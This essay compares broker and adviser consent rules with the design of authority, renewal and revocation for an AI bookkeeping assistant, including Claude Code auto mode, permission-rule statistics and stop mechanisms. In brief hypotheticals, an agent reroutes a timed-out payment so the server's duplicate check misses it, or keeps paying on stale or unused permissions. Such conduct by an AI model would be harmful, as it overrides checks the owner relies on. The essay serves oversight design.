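Under FINRA Rule 3260(d)(1), a broker's authority to choose only the price or timing of an order normally ends with the business day. The customer can extend it with a specific written instruction, signed and dated. The broker must note any use of this authority on the order ticket. Institutional customers can leave some such orders open for longer.

The rule sets no expiry date on the power to choose the shares themselves. This larger power lasts longer, but it comes with written consent and regular supervision, while discretion over price and timing may rest on a phone call that nobody can reconstruct a month later.

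Suppose an owner types "pay the printer whenever there's room in the account". The assistant's software could treat this as permission to pay one invoice, and require a new line in the mandate for any permission that lasts longer.

### When the adviser profits from the trade

An investment adviser sometimes sells a client shares that the adviser owns, or buys the client's shares for itself. An unscrupulous adviser could use these "principal trades" to unload bad investments on the client. Section 206(3) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 therefore requires the adviser to disclose its role in writing and obtain the client's consent before the trade is complete. Staff at the SEC (2019) reminded advisers that they must do this for every trade and cannot rely on blanket consent. The requirement applies even if the client has delegated all other investment decisions to the adviser.

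The SEC (1998) interprets a trade as "complete" at settlement, when the shares and the money change hands. An adviser can therefore make the trade first and ask for consent before it settles, as long as the client has enough information to decide and is free to refuse. Advisers had complained that prices moved while they were trying to reach clients. Asking after the trade also lets the client see the final price.

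The law is more relaxed about cross trades, in which the adviser acts as broker for both its client and the party on the other side. The client can consent in advance to all such trades under Rule 206(3)-2, which FindLaw reproduces, on four main conditions:

- The adviser first explains the conflict of interest in writing, and the client consents in writing.
- The adviser sends a written confirmation of each trade by the time it is complete.
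- At least once a year, the adviser reports the number of these trades and what it earned from them.
- Every confirmation and yearly report includes a prominent reminder that the client can revoke consent at any time.

Standing consent doesn't cover a trade that the adviser recommended to both sides. According to an explanation of the rule on omb.report, advance disclosure and prompt notice of each trade reduce the danger enough to make separate consents unnecessary. The adviser's gain from a cross trade is also mainly extra pay, which a client can check on a yearly statement, whereas the gain from a principal trade may be hidden in the price.

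SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, would like standing consent to cover principal trades too. In its *Request for regulatory relief for principal transactions by investment advisers* (2025), it asked the SEC to accept revocable written consent followed by confirmations. Its best argument is that clients who have granted full discretion did so to avoid being asked. It adds that delay can make clients miss a good price, that advisers must already put clients' interests first, and that a temporary rule in force from 2007 to 2016 led to no reported harm.

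The temporary rule is weaker evidence than it first appears. According to the SEC's small-firm guide, *Advisers Act Rule 206(3)-3T* (2017), advisers using the rule still had to obtain consent before each trade, though they could make the related disclosures orally. The rule also covered only accounts in which the adviser had no discretion to trade. It was therefore not a test of standing consent without trade-by-trade consent, or of any consent arrangement for the clients in SIFMA's best argument.

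The SEC does not appear to have granted the request by early December 2026. Its July rulemaking agenda, which Proskauer (2026) lists in full, has no item on section 206(3). Regulators have been more willing to relax related rules. Law360's *SEC Prepares To Relax Fund Cross-Trading Limits* reports a plan that could let funds under the same adviser trade more securities with one another. In September the SEC also let brokerages stop requiring a supervisor to approve how advisers divide bulk orders among accounts. FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026) describes that approval as having limited use in automated trading. Neither change removes a client's say over principal trades.

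A bookkeeping assistant raises the same problem if its supplier earns money from the assistant's choices. Suppose the supplier receives a fixed fee when the assistant pays with the supplier's card, and a commission when the assistant finances an invoice with a partner's loan. The firm's owner could give standing consent to the card fee and check the total each month, but should approve each loan separately, because it's much harder to tell from a statement whether the firm overpaid for a loan.

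Someone else can consent on a client's behalf, but this protects the client only if that person checks the facts independently. JD Supra describes an SEC case, apparently the one against Madison Capital Funding that Davis Polk (2026) dates to 25 February. The adviser sold loans to funds and hired an independent agent to consent for them. The agent relied on the adviser's own certificate that the price was fair, but the adviser had not reassessed the price after serious disruption in the markets. An automated reviewer that relied on the assistant's own statement of a loan's cost would protect the owner just as poorly.

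### When someone new takes over

The U.S. Code's *§ 80b–5. Investment advisory contracts* requires every advisory contract to bar the adviser from assigning it without the client's consent. The Code counts the transfer of a controlling block of the adviser's shares as an assignment, so a takeover can require new consent even if the same person keeps managing the money. The Code is stricter with investment funds, whose advisory contracts end automatically on assignment and, to continue in the long term, need approval from the directors or shareholders at least once a year. Advisers can't always settle the question of consent with standard contract language. Reed Smith (2026) reports that the SEC has charged advisers over boilerplate assignment clauses that conflicted with their duties to ordinary investors.

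Silence can count as consent in a few situations. A brokerage that closes or sells part of its business may need to move thousands of accounts, and many customers never answer letters. FINRA's *Negative Consent* (2026) accepts that a firm may sometimes transfer accounts in bulk unless customers object. It recommends that firms get written permission for this method beforehand, for example when a customer opens the account. Firms should normally give at least 30 days' notice, explain the reason for the move, and tell customers how to object and by what date. Customers who don't object shouldn't pay for the transfer. An individual broker can't use silence to move customers' accounts.

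FINRA also notes that the new firm may still need the customer's authorisation before it trades. A customer's failure to object can therefore allow an account to be transferred without giving anyone at the new firm discretion over it.

This approach would work well for replacing the bookkeeping assistant's underlying model. If the owner doesn't respond to the supplier's notice, the new model could take over reading invoices and preparing payments, but it would need the owner's explicit approval before making any payments.

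Software companies treat silence as consent more readily. Anthropic announced on 7 August that new Claude Code sessions on several plans would use auto mode from 14 August. That gave users seven days' notice, compared with FINRA's 30. Users who had set a different default kept it, and Enterprise customers had longer to prepare. The comparison is a little harsh on Anthropic, because a user can leave auto mode with a keystroke, while moving a brokerage account back takes real work. Still, a user who ignored the notice had a new reviewer deciding which actions to allow.

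### When circumstances change

Firms that manage many clients' accounts in similar ways risk having to register as an investment fund. Rule 3a-4 under the Investment Company Act offers a safe harbour, so firms that meet its conditions don't have to register. The conditions in eCFR's *§ 270.3a-4 Status of investment advisory programs* include contacting each client at least once a year to ask whether their finances, goals or restrictions have changed. Clients must also receive a written reminder to report changes and a statement of all transactions and fees every quarter.

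Article 62 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires portfolio managers to notify a retail client when the portfolio has fallen 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. The notice is due by the end of the business day.

Neither rule requires fresh consent. A client who never replies keeps the same manager with the same powers. The contact can prompt the client to reconsider, but only if the client reads it.

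### How authority ends

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, though the principal may owe damages for breaking that promise. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Authority also ends on an agreed date, when the job is done, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer want the act done.

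An agent's authority also ends when the principal dies or loses mental capacity, but again only once the agent has notice. A written power of attorney can survive incapacity, though generally not death.

An assistant may never receive that notice, and unless someone intervenes, it will go on paying a dead owner's bills for as long as its login works. If the firm is incorporated, the company is the principal, so the assistant's authority may legally continue after the owner dies, but there may be nobody left to supervise it. The owner could therefore name a deputy and set the payment server to stop unreviewed payments if nobody has opened the Friday list for two weeks.

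Apparent authority can outlast the real thing, so an owner who disconnects the assistant should tell the suppliers it has dealt with.

### The same events for an assistant

| Event | Rule for human agents | Bookkeeping example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task ends | Authority for it ends too | The firm makes its last payment for an office refit | The builder's special limit disappears |
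| The agent has a stake | Consent to each principal trade | The supplier's partner offers a loan | The owner approves each loan |
| The agent changes | No assignment without consent | The supplier installs a new model | The new model only prepares payments until it passes the firm's tests and the owner agrees |
| The powers grow | Written authority in advance | The supplier adds a tool for issuing refunds | The tool stays off until the owner adds it to the mandate |
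| The circumstances change | The agent must reconsider what the principal wants | The first invoice arrives from a foreign supplier | The owner decides whether the mandate covers foreign payments |
| Losses mount | Notice at each 10% fall | The assistant makes three bad payments in a month | Unreviewed payments pause |
| The principal withdraws or can't act | Authority ends on notice | The owner presses "stop" | The payment server refuses new orders |

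An assistant doesn't always need new authority to pay a new payee. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice within an existing grant of authority from a request that would expand the grant. If the mandate covers paying the firm's landlord, the assistant can get the landlord's account number from a directory the owner trusts. But if it receives an invoice with instructions to pay half the rent to someone else, only the owner can approve the new recipient.

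A tool can also change while its name stays the same. Suppose an update to the invoice scanner makes it send every document to an outside company. The assistant calls it as before, but the owner never agreed to that disclosure. ETDI, a research system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, has providers sign each version of a tool's definition so that software can detect a new version and check its permissions again.

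Current products cover these events unevenly. MCP's requests for extra permissions cover some cases in which an assistant's powers grow. Auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocked actions, which is somewhat like pausing after losses, though it doesn't measure damage. Anthropic designed its reviewer to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Earning the provider a commission isn't one of these criteria, so the reviewer would block a purchase that did so only for another reason.

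### How permanent permissions accumulate

Permissions tend to accumulate unless a rule ends them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, which can run almost any program on a computer. The share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic. That growth must slow, because at that pace every user would have such a rule within a year.

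Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and that another 43% had one allowing interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. Almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one if these are shares of all users, or about half did if they are shares of users with rules. 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

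Adding a rule immediately stops an annoying prompt, but deleting one has no visible benefit, and nothing reminds the user to do it. Even the broad rules that auto mode ignores stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A rule someone wrote for an afternoon's work could still be in the file months later.

Suppose the owner gives the bookkeeping assistant three standing permissions a month. It keeps using one of them and uses the other two only once. After two years there will be 72 permissions, and 48 of them will no longer be needed, but an attacker could exploit them or the model could use them by mistake. If the software removes any permission that goes unused for 90 days, without asking the owner, about 30 will remain: the nine newest and 21 older ones still in use. Android phones similarly withdraw permissions from apps that their owner hasn't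 opened for a few months.

Removing unused permissions has two weaknesses. A permission the assistant needs only once a year, such as permission to pay the insurance premium, will lapse, and the owner will have to grant it again. More seriously, frequent use doesn't prove that a permission is legitimate. If a forger's account gets onto the verified list and the assistant pays it every month, the permission will never expire, so a person still needs to read the list occasionally.

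### Stopping work in progress

Revoking a permission blocks future actions, but it may not affect those already under way. Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. Suppose the owner presses "stop" while the assistant is working through 60 payments:

| Status of the payment | Number | What can still be done |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet ordered | 31 | The payment server refuses the order |
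| Waiting on the payment server | 8 | The server cancels it |
| Scheduled at the bank for tomorrow | 5 | The firm asks the bank to cancel it |
| Timed out, with no reply from the bank | 1 | The firm asks the bank what happened |
| Settled | 15 | The firm can try to recover the money if the payment was a mistake |

A payment that times out may still have gone through, so retrying it risks paying twice. Ordinary software can prevent duplicates by giving every attempt at the same payment the same identifier. But an AI agent may change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the payment in two or using another tool, so that the server no longer recognizes the second attempt as a repeat. The server should therefore compare invoices and suppliers as well as identifiers.

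The stop button should act directly on the payment server. The law makes revocation effective when the agent has notice, which is fair to a person who might otherwise be liable for an honest mistake, but software doesn't need that protection. The server can record which version of the owner's mandate each payment relies on and reject the payment if the owner has withdrawn that version, even if the model has not received notice.

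The stop also has to reach other agents working on the task. When a user revokes a permission, MiniScope cancels the session tokens that depend on it. VERA, another system in the survey, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as someone else has independently authorised it. If the firm's accountant had separately given the invoice reader access to the inbox, the reader could keep using it after the owner revoked permission. That may be correct, but the screen that confirms the stop should show the owner that the reader still has access.

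Revoking an assistant's access doesn't take back information it already has. If the assistant has copied the wage file into its notes, for example, closing its access to the payroll folder doesn't delete the copy.

### A renewal schedule for the bookkeeper

Renewal requests compete for the attention the owner needs for checking invoices. The owner already reviews about 30 a month, including the first invoices from new payees, and the mandate already requires approval for changed account numbers. A reasonable schedule adds few questions to these:

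| Trigger | What the owner decides | Extra questions a year |
|---|---|---|
| New payee or changed account number | Whether to add it to the verified list, during the existing review | 0 |
| Loan or service that earns the supplier a commission | Whether to accept this one | 6 |
| New model version | Whether it may pay, given its test results | 4 |
| New tool or kind of payee | Whether to extend the mandate | 3 |
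| Three bad unreviewed payments in a month | Whether to resume | 1 |
| Lapsed permission the firm still needs | Whether to restore it | 2 |
| End of a quarter | Which payees and permissions to keep | 3 |
| End of the mandate in March | Whether to write a new one | 1 |

The total is 20 questions a year, compared with about 360 invoice reviews. If the short questions take three minutes each, the quarterly reviews 20 minutes and the yearly one an hour, the schedule takes just under three hours of the owner's time, worth about $110. The frequencies are guesses, but even twice as many questions would add less than one a week.

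A stricter renewal schedule could easily be worse. If the firm has 200 regular suppliers and the owner has to reapprove each one every month, a weekly session would grow to nearly 60 questions. Under the fatigue assumptions used earlier for invoices, the owner's catch rate would fall from 70% to 20% by about the fiftieth question, and the large invoices might be among the last.

The loss trigger needs a number that suits the firm. A tenth of its monthly payments, in imitation of the EU rule, would be $60,000, more than three times what it would lose in an average month with no checks at all. Counting bad payments works better. If the owner reviews the 30 riskiest invoices, about one bad payment a month gets through among the rest. When bad payments occur independently at an average of m a month, the chance of three or more in a month is:

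P = 1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2)

With m = 1, this is 8%, so the trigger would go off about once a year even if nothing had changed. If a faulty update tripled the rate to m = 3, the chance of the trigger going off would be 58% in the first month and 82% within two months. A trigger of four bad payments would cause fewer false alarms but would catch the faulty update in the first month only 35% of the time. Both triggers depend on somebody comparing payments with suppliers' statements, because duplicates that nobody notices aren't counted.

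If the owner doesn't respond to a renewal request, the assistant should lose some of its authority but keep working. Suppose the supplier sends a reminder 30 days before the mandate expires, listing what has changed since the last renewal: 14 new payees, one new tool and two bad payments. If the owner hasn't answered by 31 March, the assistant keeps reading invoices and preparing payments but stops making them. The firm may pay some bills late, but a year-old mandate won't become permanent by default.

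### Where the comparison with brokers fails

Brokers must hold a licence, pass exams and register, and a regulator can bar them, so a customer who consents to a new broker knows that somebody has checked a few basics. Nobody licenses new versions of a bookkeeping model, so for now the firm has to rely on its own tests or its supplier's. Zhang and Xu favour certification that would require explicit authorisation, revocability and records that an auditor can check, but a certificate would mean little after an update unless somebody repeated the tests.

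A broker who exceeds a customer's authority can lose money and a career, and so has a strong reason to ask when in doubt. An AI assistant doesn't have that reason, because it has no savings or licence to lose. Training may make it cautious, but renewing consent shouldn't depend on that caution. Ordinary software has to detect a new model version or an expired mandate and trigger the renewal.

Advisers also owe their clients a duty of loyalty. SIFMA can argue for dropping trade-by-trade consent partly because that duty would remain. The argument doesn't apply to a software supplier that owes the firm only what the contract requires. If the supplier profits from a choice, the owner's consent may be the only protection. That is a reason to be stricter about commissions than the law is about cross trades.

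Time limits are less useful for an AI assistant because it can act so quickly. A broker with discretion until the end of the day might place a dozen orders, while an assistant could pay a month's invoices in the same period. The owner should therefore limit authority by number and amount as well as by date. There can also be less time to ask for consent between a transaction and its settlement. Most American share trades settle on the next business day, but an instant bank transfer settles in seconds, so the firm has time to refuse only if its own server holds the payment.

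Software can also run in many copies, so a model update can change the assistant at thousands of firms on the same morning. A flaw in the update would reach all of them before any owner had seen a month's results. By contrast, when customers authorise a named broker, a change of broker affects only the limited number of accounts that one person can handle. Suppliers could reduce the risk of a widespread flaw by releasing updates to a few volunteers first.

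The owner has one advantage over a broker's customer, who can't rerun last year's trades with a new broker to see what would have happened. The owner's supplier can give the new model last year's invoices and a payment tool that moves no money, compare its decisions with the old model's, and bring the owner only the cases where they differ. If the new version disappoints, the supplier may also be able to restore the old one, at least until the developer retires it.
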